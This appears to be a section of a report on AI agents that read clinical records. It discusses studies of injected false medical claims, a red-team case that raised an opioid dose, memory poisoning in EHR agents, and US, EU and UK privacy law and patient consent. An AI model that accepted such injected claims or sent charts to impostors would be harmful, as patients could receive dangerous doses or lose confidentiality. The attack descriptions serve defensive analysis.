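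An attacker can mislead a model with false information alone, without giving it a command. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding one sentence supporting a wrong answer, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule, to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71% to 38%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong.

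The false sentence overturned 36% of correct answers from GPT-5.4, 40% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, all more recent models set to reason at some length before answering. Gemini had the highest accuracy of any configuration on the original questions, at 83.5%, so medical knowledge did not guarantee resistance to the false sentence. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that the best patient-facing agents pass 97% to 99% of simulated conversations and catch risks such as a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. Such scores are welcome, but a buyer should still ask for separate results from tests with false text in the record.

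The sentence's effect depended heavily on its apparent source. Claims presented as a patient's own belief overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 65% for plain statements and 69.5% for claims attributed to a guideline, discharge note or similar authority. A forged hospital letter is therefore likely to be more dangerous for the clinic than a false claim in a patient's message.

In MedMisBench, false statements did less damage when the models also saw a true statement supporting the right answer. Only 19% of correct answers then changed, and fewer than 10% for the stronger commercial models. A real chart often contains evidence that contradicts a false letter, but the agent has to retrieve that evidence for it to help. In a harder subset of questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web reduced successful attacks from 81.5% to 16%. A general warning that the added text might be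 false helped less, reducing successful attacks by 10 to 14 percentage points.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses and judged 34 of them wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. In total, 75 of the 89 were wrong, a much higher share than in the benchmark as a whole, so the panel's result can't be used to estimate how often attacks cause serious harm.

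Some specialists would call this text misinformation rather than prompt injection. The result for the patient is the same, and a filter that looks for commands will miss the text because it contains none. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) reports that teams of medical agents that discuss a case do not reliably catch such text either.

### A changed dose in a clinical note

Wrong medical advice can affect more decisions once it enters a patient's chart, because later decisions may rely on it. In the nearest public demonstration on a real product, the security company Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a telehealth company, and made it triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The researchers typed the text themselves, so this was direct injection. Most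 of the changes lasted only for that session, but SC Media reports that the altered dose could carry over into a clinical note, which would then go to a human clinician for approval.

Doctronic also supplies the AI that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot without a doctor's direct sign-off. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the company's co-CEO Matt Pavelle replied that Mindgard had tested a different system. The Utah system reads the patient's medications from their records, can only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 190, and cannot change a dose. It excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. Mindgard could not test whether these limits hold.

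The Utah design gives a patient's record more weight than the conversation. This is sensible, but it makes the record's accuracy more important. The system also checks the state's prescription database, so a single false chart entry should not be enough to get a drug.

### How a false entry could spread

Suppose a forged letter leads a clinic's agent to record in the clinic's medication list that a cardiologist has doubled a patient's dose of a blood thinner. A doctor preparing for the next visit copies the list into a new note, and an AI summary repeats the false dose. When another agent later handles a refill request, the chart contains that dose in three places, and the three entries seem to confirm one another.

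Parts of this sequence are ordinary practice. Sakib and colleagues note that progress notes often contain text copied from earlier notes. KFF Health News describes AI scribes that draft a note from a recorded visit. The draft often goes into the EHR before the doctor reviews and signs it, and any error the doctor misses becomes part of a signed note.

Models also accept false statements in charts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that took real hospital discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One recommendation advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the 20 models accepted the false information in almost 47% of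 cases when it appeared in a hospital note, but in only 9% when it came from a Reddit post. OpenAI's models were the least susceptible. Together with MedMisBench, this is good evidence that models reading a chart are more likely to accept a statement simply because it is there.

A poisoned memory can make an agent confuse two patients, and the error can affect more people when staff share the agent's memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an experimental EHR agent with shared memory, in which a false link planted by one user could mislead colleagues who later asked about the patient. The attacker needed user access to the agent, and the attack changed the agent's memory rather than the patient's chart.

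There is less evidence for the first step, in which injected text makes an agent write a false entry. Agents can also make this kind of error without any injection. In *ATBench* (2026), a simulated agent recorded a positive COVID-19 status even though the result was unverified and conflicted with a negative laboratory result. It is reasonable to infer from the tests of advice that a letter containing injected text could cause a similar entry, but none of these studies demonstrates it in a working record system.

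The usual test environments make it hard to study what happens after an agent writes a false entry in a medical record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) explains that MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks for agents working with health records, uses a server that acknowledges new orders without saving them. Researchers can see what an agent tries to write, but later agents can't read it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses a server with a permanent database, in which agents can create medication orders, referrals and messages to patients. Researchers could use a system like this to test whether one agent's false entry misleads the next.

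How often clinicians would notice is also unknown. A pharmacist might question the doubled dose, or the patient might mention that nobody had changed it. But correcting the medication list would still leave the false dose in the doctor's note and the summary. A clinic that lets an agent write to charts therefore needs to record which entries the agent made and which document each came from, so that staff can find the copies too.

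## Which laws protect the records an agent reads

A discharge summary can fall under strict medical privacy law in a hospital's system, but under ordinary consumer law once the patient copies it into a chatbot. It helps to establish who runs the agent, and then whose data it reads, before asking which law applies.

| Who runs the agent | Main law | The supplier's position |
|---|---|---|
| A US clinic, hospital or insurer | HIPAA, plus any stricter state law | Business associate |
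| A US patient using a consumer assistant | Federal Trade Commission Act and state privacy laws | Answers to the consumer and the regulators directly |
| A clinic in the EU | GDPR and national health law | Usually a processor |
| A clinic in the UK | UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018 and the duty of confidence | Usually a processor |
| A patient in the EU or UK using a consumer assistant | GDPR or UK GDPR | Usually a controller |

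These laws govern who may use a record, for what purpose and under which contracts. None of them mentions prompt injection, but a clinic that follows them closely will usually give its agent less access, so an injected instruction can do less damage.

### What HIPAA allows a clinic's agent to do

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) controls the use of protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information. The government first issued the rule in December 2000 and modified it in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). The rule binds covered entities, which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that electronically send standard transactions such as insurance claims. Nearly every clinic sends these transactions, though a practice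 that takes only cash may fall outside the rule.

A covered entity may use PHI without the patient's written authorisation for treatment, payment and health care operations. Operations include quality reviews, staff training and running the business. Most marketing, and any sale of PHI, needs the patient's authorisation. The inbox agent's ordinary work is permitted because answering a question about ibuprofen is treatment and chasing an unpaid bill is payment. The same rule applies whether a nurse or software does the permitted task, so a clinic needs no special permission to have an agent do it.

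The law restricts some records more than others. Anyone other than the therapist generally needs the patient's authorisation to use psychotherapy notes kept apart from the main chart, and a separate federal regulation protects records from many addiction treatment programmes. State laws that protect patients more strictly than HIPAA also apply. An agent that searches everything in the EHR could retrieve such records for a task that doesn't justify it, so the clinic has to find out where these records are stored before it connects the agent.

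The permission for treatment also depends on the recipient being who they claim to be. HIPAA requires a covered entity to verify the identity and authority of anyone requesting PHI whom it doesn't already know. If a letter asks the agent to send a patient's chart to an unfamiliar address, someone has to check the address against a source the letter's author doesn't control, such as the clinic's own provider directory. The agent can't satisfy this duty by judging that the letter looks professional.

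If a prompt injection makes the agent send a chart to an impostor, a court might not count this as a prohibited disclosure by the clinic. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out $4.3 million in penalties against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost patients' data through a stolen laptop and two missing USB drives. The court held that "disclosure" means an affirmative act that releases information to someone outside the organisation, not a passive loss. A clinic could argue that an injection is closer to a theft. The government could answer that the clinic's own software wrote a message and sent it to an outsider, which is more like an affirmative act than losing a laptop is. The government's argument seems stronger, but the 2021 case did not involve an agent. The clinic's duty to report a breach doesn't depend on which argument wins, because the definition of a breach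 also includes information that an outsider acquires.

### The business associate agreement

A company that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf is a business associate, and the two need a written contract called a business associate agreement before any records are shared. If the EHR company supplies the agent and another company runs the language model behind it, the model company is also a business associate, as a subcontractor. The clinic signs an agreement with the EHR company, which must sign one with the model company on terms at least as strict. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, considers a cloud company a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no decryption key.

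The contract must state how the supplier may use the records and forbid other uses. It must also oblige the supplier to:

- protect the records and follow the HIPAA Security Rule, whose planned revision Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) puts at July 2027;
- report uses that the contract doesn't allow, including breaches;
- help the clinic meet patients' requests to see or correct their records;
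- return or destroy the records when the contract ends, where this is feasible.

HHS has penalised clinics for skipping the contract even when nobody had attacked them. Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina agreed to pay $750,000 in 2016 after it gave a vendor X-ray films and related information on 17,300 patients without a contract. A nurse who pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account creates the same problem for her employer, because the chatbot's supplier has not signed a contract with the clinic. Several AI companies will sign one for their business products but not for their consumer products, so a clinic cannot tell from a model's name whether a contract covers its use.

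A signed agreement allocates responsibility and gives the clinic something to enforce, but it doesn't make the agent harder to mislead. Standard agreements were written for storage and billing companies and may leave out the terms that matter most for an agent. A clinic can ask for the supplier's logs, which it would need after an attack like ShadowLeak, and for notice before the supplier adds tools. If a new tool sends a patient's name and diagnosis to another company, that company needs to be in the chain of contracts.

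Many agreements include a clause that lets the supplier remove identifying details from the records and use the rest for its own purposes, such as improving its products. HIPAA permits this if the supplier uses one of the rule's two de-identification methods, and the resulting data is no longer PHI. A clinic that doesn't want its patients' notes used this way has to strike out the clause.

### How much of the chart the agent may read

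HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires a covered entity to make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information (PHI) to what is needed for the purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by one, but it still applies to a clinic's internal uses of its own records. People often misread the exemption as letting anyone who treats a patient read everything.

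In the ibuprofen example, the standard applies when the agent searches the clinic's own chart, because that is an internal use. It also applies when the clinic discloses PHI to the company that runs the model, because the company isn't a provider. If the agent then asks the cardiologist for a letter, that request is exempt. The reply to the patient is exempt too, since people may receive their own information without this limit. So the exception mostly covers records sent between clinicians, and the standard still applies when chart text is added to the model's input.

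For internal uses, the clinic must identify which people or groups in its workforce need access to PHI, which kinds they need, and under what conditions. It also may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. Clinics commonly give doctors access to whole charts, reasoning that treatment is unpredictable. That justification is weaker for an agent. To answer a question about ibuprofen, it needs the medication list, allergies, kidney results and relevant diagnoses, but it's hard to see why it would need counselling notes from 2011.

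The argument against hiding old notes from the agent is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. A bleeding ulcer recorded in 2011 would matter a great deal for this patient, and a clinic that hid it from the agent could cause the harm it hoped to avoid. "Reasonable efforts" leaves room for a clinic to let the agent search the whole chart of the patient who wrote in, while blocking access to every other patient's chart for that task. The law probably doesn't require narrower limits for a clinical question, although an agent that only books appointments should see far less.

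These are the exceptions in force in December 2026. HHS's 2021 proposal to change the Privacy Rule included a new exception for providers and insurers coordinating an individual patient's care. A clinic that wants to rely on such an exception should check the wording of the final rule.

### Patients who connect their own records

Whether HIPAA protects a medical record depends on which organisation holds it. If a patient downloads her chart and gives it to an AI assistant she chose, HIPAA still covers the clinic's copy but usually not the assistant's, because the assistant's supplier is neither treating her nor working for her clinic. Any protection for the assistant's copy then comes from other laws and the supplier's promises.

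This became common in early 2026. In January, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, Anthropic let paying US users connect their records to Claude, and Amazon added an assistant called Health AI to the app of One Medical, its chain of medical practices. Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March.

People with complicated illnesses have good reason to want an assistant that can read all their records at once. Kristen Valdes runs b.well Connected Health, the company OpenAI chose to link records to ChatGPT Health, and her daughter has a rare disease and specialists in several states. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Valdes has had to navigate more than 40 patient portals for her. Such an assistant would save a parent a lot of work, but it would also hold a more complete history than any single hospital has, and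 an injected instruction could expose all of it.

The same supplier's products can fall under different laws. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell versions of their products to hospitals under business associate agreements, and HIPAA covers those versions. Amazon's assistant is a mixed case because HIPAA binds One Medical as a health care provider and would normally cover an assistant acting for the practice. To work out which rules apply, patients can look for a statement of which company holds the data and in what capacity. A claim that a consumer app is "HIPAA compliant" may mean only that its maker has chosen to adopt similar safeguards, which HHS could not enforce.

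### What US consumer law still covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used it against health companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had shared users' health data with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. The FTC can therefore act against a supplier that breaks a promise to keep medical records separate from other chats or never to train on them.

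Poor security can break the same law without any false promise, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 in a case about the hotel group Wyndham. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A leak through indirect prompt injection would meet the second condition fairly easily, since patients can't avoid text they can't see. The dispute would be over the third, with the supplier arguing that the assistant is useful because it reads web pages and records together, and that no company can prevent every attack. Much would then depend on whether the supplier had left out precautions that competitors use.

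Patients can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. A separate FTC rule requires many health apps to report breaches.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, was written largely for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Its broad definition of health data includes what a company infers about someone's health from other facts. A company needs consent to collect this data and separate consent to share it, unless either is necessary for a service the consumer asked for. Selling it requires the consumer's signed authorisation. Consumers can also have their data deleted and demand a list of the third parties that received it.

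When an assistant with connected records reads a chart to explain a test result, that use is clearly "necessary for a service", but keeping the chart afterwards to improve the model requires separate consent because the service doesn't depend on it. The act also requires companies to restrict access to the data and maintain reasonable security. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, so the act poses a greater legal risk to suppliers than Nevada's otherwise similar statute, which only the state can enforce.

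California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats a business that offers consumers software for managing their medical information as a health care provider. A consumer assistant with a dedicated health section seems to fit this description, but a general chatbot may not, even if someone pastes a lab result into it. Patients can each claim $1,000 for a negligent release of their records without proving a loss. If a release affected many users, the total could far exceed most regulators' fines.

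A patient in a state without such a law relies on the FTC, general state consumer law and the terms of service for protection. Those terms may let the supplier change its practices later, so the section on deletion is worth reading before connecting anything.

### The November 2026 Privacy Rule

HHS has made it easier to move records into consumer apps. Its amendments to the Privacy Rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, at 91 Fed. Reg. 74848, and take effect on 19 January 2027, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. Organisations have longer to comply, but sources differ on the exact date. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, puts the deadline at 180 days after the effective date, which would be Sunday 18 July 2027. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives Monday 19 July.

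The rule confirms that patients may receive their electronic records through a "personal health application". Pennic describes this as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. If the provider can produce the records in the form the app uses, it must send them free of charge within 15 calendar days, with one possible extension of 30 more. The old 30-day limit applies until the compliance date.

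The definition places these apps outside HIPAA. The amendments therefore give patients a faster, free way to move their records to apps where the Privacy Rule doesn't protect them, and they add no privacy duties for those apps. This is a reasonable choice if one thinks people should control their own information, but it leaves more of the protection to the FTC and to state laws, which vary a good deal.

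Under HHS's earlier guidance on apps, a covered entity generally can't withhold records over concerns about what an app will do with them. It isn't liable for what happens after the transfer, unless the app was built for it or acts on its behalf. A hospital that recommends a particular assistant to patients should therefore get advice on whether either exception applies. It can still tell patients that HIPAA will no longer cover the copy they send.

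False requests are a harder problem. Someone pretending to be a patient could ask a clinic to send the records to an app the impostor controls, and a 15-day limit gives the clinic less time to notice. The new rule bars unreasonable identity checks, such as requiring a notarised form or a visit in person, but sources disagree about which checks it still allows. Gayed writes that a provider may not use a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, an article from a compliance directory, says that providers keep some discretion and need not always choose the least burdensome method. It adds that the rule doesn't specifically confirm that a provider may contact the patient to ask whether she requested a transfer to a particular app.

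The same article reports a warning from CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, and other organisations that verifying someone's identity, matching them to the right chart and confirming that they approved the recipient are separate tasks. An inbox agent that receives a message asking it to send "my records" to a new app could easily treat them as one. It is safer for the agent to reply with a link to the clinic's usual process, where the patient logs in, and to be unable to start the transfer itself. The rule doesn't let a clinic accept requests only through its portal, so staff will still have to handle requests from patients who can't or won't log in.

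In a less noticed change, providers may now share PHI without the patient's authorisation with social services agencies, community organisations and home care providers to coordinate that patient's care. This could help, for example, a diabetic patient who misses appointments because he is about to lose his home. But many of these recipients fall outside HIPAA, and a clinic is less likely to know them than to know the local hospital. An agent that has learned to expect record requests from small charities will have more trouble telling fake requests from real ones, so a list of organisations that staff have already checked becomes more valuable.

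The rule also gives clinics extra time to update existing contracts. According to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, which is labelled as AI-written, qualifying business associate agreements can stay as they are until 18 January 2028 or until the parties renew or modify them on or after 19 July 2027, whichever comes first. The extra time applies only to the contracts, so if the agent's supplier holds part of a patient's record, the clinic must still get that part to the patient within the new limit.

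### Two legal grounds in Europe and the UK

European law depends less than HIPAA does on who holds the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any organisation in the EU that handles personal data, and to many outside it that offer services to people there. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. A patient who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes has no duties under either law, but the company that supplies it does. The record therefore does not lose legal protection when the patient shares it with that company, as an American patient's record can under HIPAA. This may be one reason OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of the launch of ChatGPT Health.

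Health data is special category data, which the GDPR bans organisations from processing unless an exception in Article 9 applies. They also need a legal basis under Article 6. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023, in a case about a German health insurance medical service, that an organisation relying on Article 9's health care exception still needs a basis under Article 6.

An NHS practice's Article 6 basis is normally its public task, while a private clinic might rely on its legitimate interests or its contract with the patient. Both would usually also rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical diagnosis, care and the management of health services. It requires a professional bound by secrecy to do the processing or take responsibility for it. A clinic can use this condition for the inbox agent as long as it is in charge of the agent. The supplier of a consumer assistant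 has no such professional, so it will generally need the user's explicit consent.

A patient's consent often can't cover a whole medical record, because the record also contains other people's data, such as a mother's breast cancer or a partner's infection, and the patient can't consent on their behalf. The supplier then needs another legal ground for using those people's data, and it isn't obvious which one would fit.

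The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, it has no exception for treatment, so it also applies when the agent requests a letter from another hospital or sends one. Because the data must be adequate, a clinic also fails the principle if it gives the agent so little of the chart that the agent misses a penicillin allergy.

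Two regulators have written specifically about agents. One is the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, which published guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. The guidance treats an agent as a means by which an organisation processes data, so the organisation stays responsible however independently the agent works. It also advises organisations to separate what an agent remembers for different purposes and to limit how long the agent keeps it. For a clinic, this advice supports using an agent that carries nothing over from one patient to the next. The guidance is the AEPD's interpretation of the GDPR and doesn't bind courts or other countries' regulators, though a clinic in France or Italy would find it hard to justify ignoring it entirely.

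In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. It also warned that agents may process more personal data than they need or infer health details unintentionally. A purpose such as "manage the inbox" is too broad in this way. A clinic would do better to list the tasks, such as answering medication questions and rebooking appointments, and decide what the agent may read for each one.

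The ICO's January report sets out the regulator's early thinking. It is not formal guidance, so an organisation can't cite it as an approved way to comply. The ICO has also been working on guidance about automated decisions and a statutory code of practice for AI. A UK clinic should check the status of both before it signs a contract, since final versions would carry more weight than the report.

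### Controllers, processors and a deceived agent

The GDPR divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A clinic that deploys an inbox agent is the controller, and the supplier is usually its processor. Article 28 requires the clinic to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to sign a contract with it. The processor may act only on the clinic's documented instructions, needs the clinic's authorisation before it brings in other processors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends.

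These terms resemble a business associate agreement, except that a processor that starts deciding its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's full duties. If an AI supplier trains its next model on the clinic's letters, it needs its own legal basis and its own Article 9 condition, and the condition will be hard to find. The clinic also needs a ground for handing over the letters for this purpose.

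A single agent task may involve the record system, a model host, a search service and an email provider, which makes the chain of processors hard to follow. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, said in October 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. Controllers can do this more easily if the agent has a short, fixed list of tools than if it can choose among tools while it works.

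An injected instruction is not among the controller's documented instructions, but both the clinic and the supplier still have to secure the data appropriately. The Court of Justice ruled on this duty in December 2023, after hackers stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax authority. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The court also held that a person's fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage that deserves compensation.

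Under this ruling, a clinic using the inbox agent would be better off than under strict liability, but it would still have to explain why it gave one unsupervised system access to outside letters, full charts and outgoing mail after regulators and security agencies had published warnings. Records of the alternatives it considered would help it more than the supplier's assurances.

### Decisions without a human

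Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European regulators give decisions that affect someone's access to health services as an example. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation may make it only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. It must also have suitable safeguards.

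Much of the inbox agent's work, such as confirming an appointment or explaining how to take a tablet, doesn't involve a significant decision. Refusing a repeat prescription probably does, and so does filing a message about chest pain as routine, even if the people setting up the software wouldn't think of that as a decision. A clinic should judge each kind of output by what happens to the patient afterwards, not by what the supplier calls it.

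Adding a person to the process doesn't always avoid the restriction. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. If staff open messages in the order the agent ranked them and seldom reach the bottom of the list, the ranking may be the decision. The reviewer needs the authority and time to disagree with the ranking, and needs to see enough of the original message to judge whether the ranking is right.

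In February 2026, new provisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. They loosen the rules for many automated decisions but largely keep the restriction on significant decisions that use special category data. Health data is in that category, so a supplier's claim that the UK has relaxed the law on automated decisions doesn't hold for most of what an NHS practice does.

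### The UK duty of confidence

Doctors in the UK also owe patients a duty of confidence established by court decisions, which a clinic must satisfy in addition to data protection law. Under this duty, it may share confidential information if the patient consents, if the law requires or permits it, or if there is an overriding public interest. Consent can be implied when the information is shared for the patient's own care. For example, someone who agrees to see a cardiologist expects the practice to send a letter. Consent under the GDPR is a different concept and must be explicit for health data. An NHS practice can rely on implied consent for confidentiality and on "public task" as its legal basis under data protection law. Whether implied consent is ethically sufficient for an AI agent is a separate question.

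Implied consent covers only uses of their records that patients would reasonably expect, and testing software is not one of them. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, partly to test an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. In 2017 the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patients' information, concluded that implied consent was not an appropriate basis for sharing the records, because DeepMind received them for testing rather than for those patients' care. The ICO ruled the same year that the trust had broken data protection law.

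A clinic can easily make this mistake before its agent answers any messages, by using last year's inbox, with real charts attached, to test whether the agent resists injected instructions. Those patients wrote to their doctor about their own care, and most would be surprised to learn that their messages were used for testing. Invented patients avoid this problem, and they are the only responsible choice when the test is meant to show whether data leaks.

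## Consent, confidentiality and fairness to patients

A clinic can treat patients unfairly even when it has a lawful purpose and the right contracts for its agent. Patients may reasonably want to know whether software reads their messages to their doctor, whether they can refuse, and what happens to them if the software sends the reply to a stranger.

### Why confidentiality matters to medicine

Doctors need facts that patients would tell hardly anyone else. A patient who hides how much he drinks may be prescribed a drug that damages his liver. The American Medical Association's ethics opinion *3.2.1 Confidentiality* (2022) bases the duty of confidentiality on this need, saying that patients should feel free to disclose everything relevant so that the physician can help them. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, warns in *Confidentiality* that patients may avoid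 seeking help or play down symptoms if they expect doctors to disclose their information without their consent or without giving them some control over it.

The GMC counts giving someone access to records as a disclosure, even within a healthcare team. By this definition, a clinic discloses records as soon as it lets an agent's supplier process them, before any attack. This can be proper, since the AMA allows physicians to share information for care or health care operations without specific consent, but it asks them to share only the minimum necessary and to tell the patient when feasible. The AMA wrote this exception for sharing with "other health care personnel". An agent can serve the same purposes, but it less clearly counts as personnel.

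Some evidence suggests that AI tools make patients more guarded. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 New York patients whose doctors had used AI scribes to draft visit notes. For a routine physical, 63% said a scribe would not change their behaviour. But 35% would censor what they said about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 52% about illicit activity. In *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, a Canadian interviewee said that software searching past visits would make them wary of what they told any clinician.

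Other patients like these tools. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* found that most respondents wanted a scribe at future visits, though most were 70 or older and the survey did not specifically assess privacy. None of this research measured whether people write less openly to an inbox agent. If they did, a clinic would struggle to notice, because the chart would not show that they had left anything out.

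### Privacy as appropriate flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information, rather than to secrecy. A clinic does not protect a patient's privacy by withholding test results from her cardiologist, because everyone involved expects the cardiologist to have them.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared. In a referral, the clinic sends test results to a cardiologist in confidence, for the patient's treatment. If a forged letter makes the agent send the same results to an impostor, the recipient has changed and the condition no longer holds, although the message may look identical.

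New practices often break old norms, and some are improvements. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares it with the new practice by their effects on people's interests, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. The last test matters most here because patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie, change doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. An agent that answered messages faster but made patients less candid could therefore work against the purposes of medicine.

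In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) apply the theory to attacks. An attacker makes a false claim about one of the five elements, such as that a specialist is now treating the patient, and the disclosure would be appropriate if the claim were true. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some honest requests. A clinic that makes its agent stricter will therefore delay care for some patients to protect others, unless somebody can check the claim independently, as staff often can by telephoning the hospital.

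Researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revision for agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work across many settings at once, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. This is less of a problem for an agent in a clinic, where the norms are old and well known, than for a personal assistant that handles someone's health, job and shopping together.

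### Consent to a risk nobody can measure

Surgeons can often give patients a rough rate of serious bleeding because hospitals have counted cases, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the risk of prompt injection in an inbox agent. Attack success rates in published tests range from almost nothing to nearly 100%, and nobody knows how often attackers will try. The risk can also change when the supplier updates the model.

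Consent can be meaningful even when the risk is uncertain. People join trials of new drugs with unknown dangers, but researchers tell them what is unknown, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and somebody watches for harm and can stop the trial. A clinic that relies on patients' consent to an uncertain risk should offer them similar protection.

The harder problem is that patients share this risk, whereas someone who tries a new drug mainly risks her own health. If an agent can search every chart, a malicious letter about one patient could expose the records of another who had refused to have the agent involved. A consent form can't prevent this, so the clinic has to restrict the agent to one patient's chart at a time.

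A clinic can also apparently get more patients to consent by telling them less. In the study by Lawrence and colleagues, 84 of the 103 patients consented after a brief description of the scribe, but only 57 did when the description included the AI's features, data storage and the company's involvement. The respondents were mostly college graduates, recruited and paid through a research platform, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

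Many of the clinicians in that study did not know how the data was stored or secured. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* similarly found that physicians struggled to answer questions about storage and breaches, so patients could go through the consent procedure without being properly informed. Doctors who cannot say where a recording is stored will find it even harder to explain how hidden instructions in a letter could affect an AI agent.

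Nissenbaum criticises "notice and choice" because it treats almost any practice as acceptable once people have been told about it and have agreed. The clinic should decide whether the agent is safe enough to offer before asking anyone to accept it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly argues that consent is a process, not a liability waiver.

### People who never agreed

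Medical records describe many people besides the patient. NHS England's *Redacting information for online record access* lists examples such as a neighbour's report that a relative may be abusing an elderly person, letters about several family members, and reports from multi-agency meetings on the most dangerous domestic abuse cases. The meeting reports can contain details about the victim, the children and the perpetrator, including criminal records.

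Asking all these people for permission would be impractical and sometimes dangerous. NHS England's *What is safeguarding?* explains that a practice does not need consent to store safeguarding information when there is a concern. The people described therefore depend entirely on the practice to protect them, and they cannot opt out of an agent they do not know about.

GP practices in England can hide an entry from the patient's online view, but staff still see it. According to Pulse, the Royal College of General Practitioners says in its guidance that hidden information also stays available to decision-support software. An agent that writes to patients and has ordinary staff access could probably read it too. Suppose a man asks why social services visited his house. Even without an attacker, the agent could search his notes or his mother's linked notes, find a neighbour's report, and tell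 him who made it.

The markers that hide entries can also disappear when a record moves to another practice, so an agent there might have no sign that anything was sensitive.

Hiding an entry in a patient's record can still reveal information. NHS England describes Ella, a 28-year-old who tells her GP that her husband is controlling and verbally abusive. Her husband can read her online record, so the GP hides the consultation. But if her husband knows she attended, he may infer from the missing entry what she said. An agent that replied "I cannot discuss part of your record" would create the same danger.

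### The case for giving agents access

Refusing agents access to records can also harm patients. The GMC warns that patients may be at risk when the people caring for them lack accurate, up-to-date information. An agent that reads every incoming letter might notice that nobody has acted on a cardiologist's request, or find an urgent message that would otherwise wait until Monday. Bettelheim reports that AI can help health care providers reduce administrative work, ease burnout and coordinate care better.

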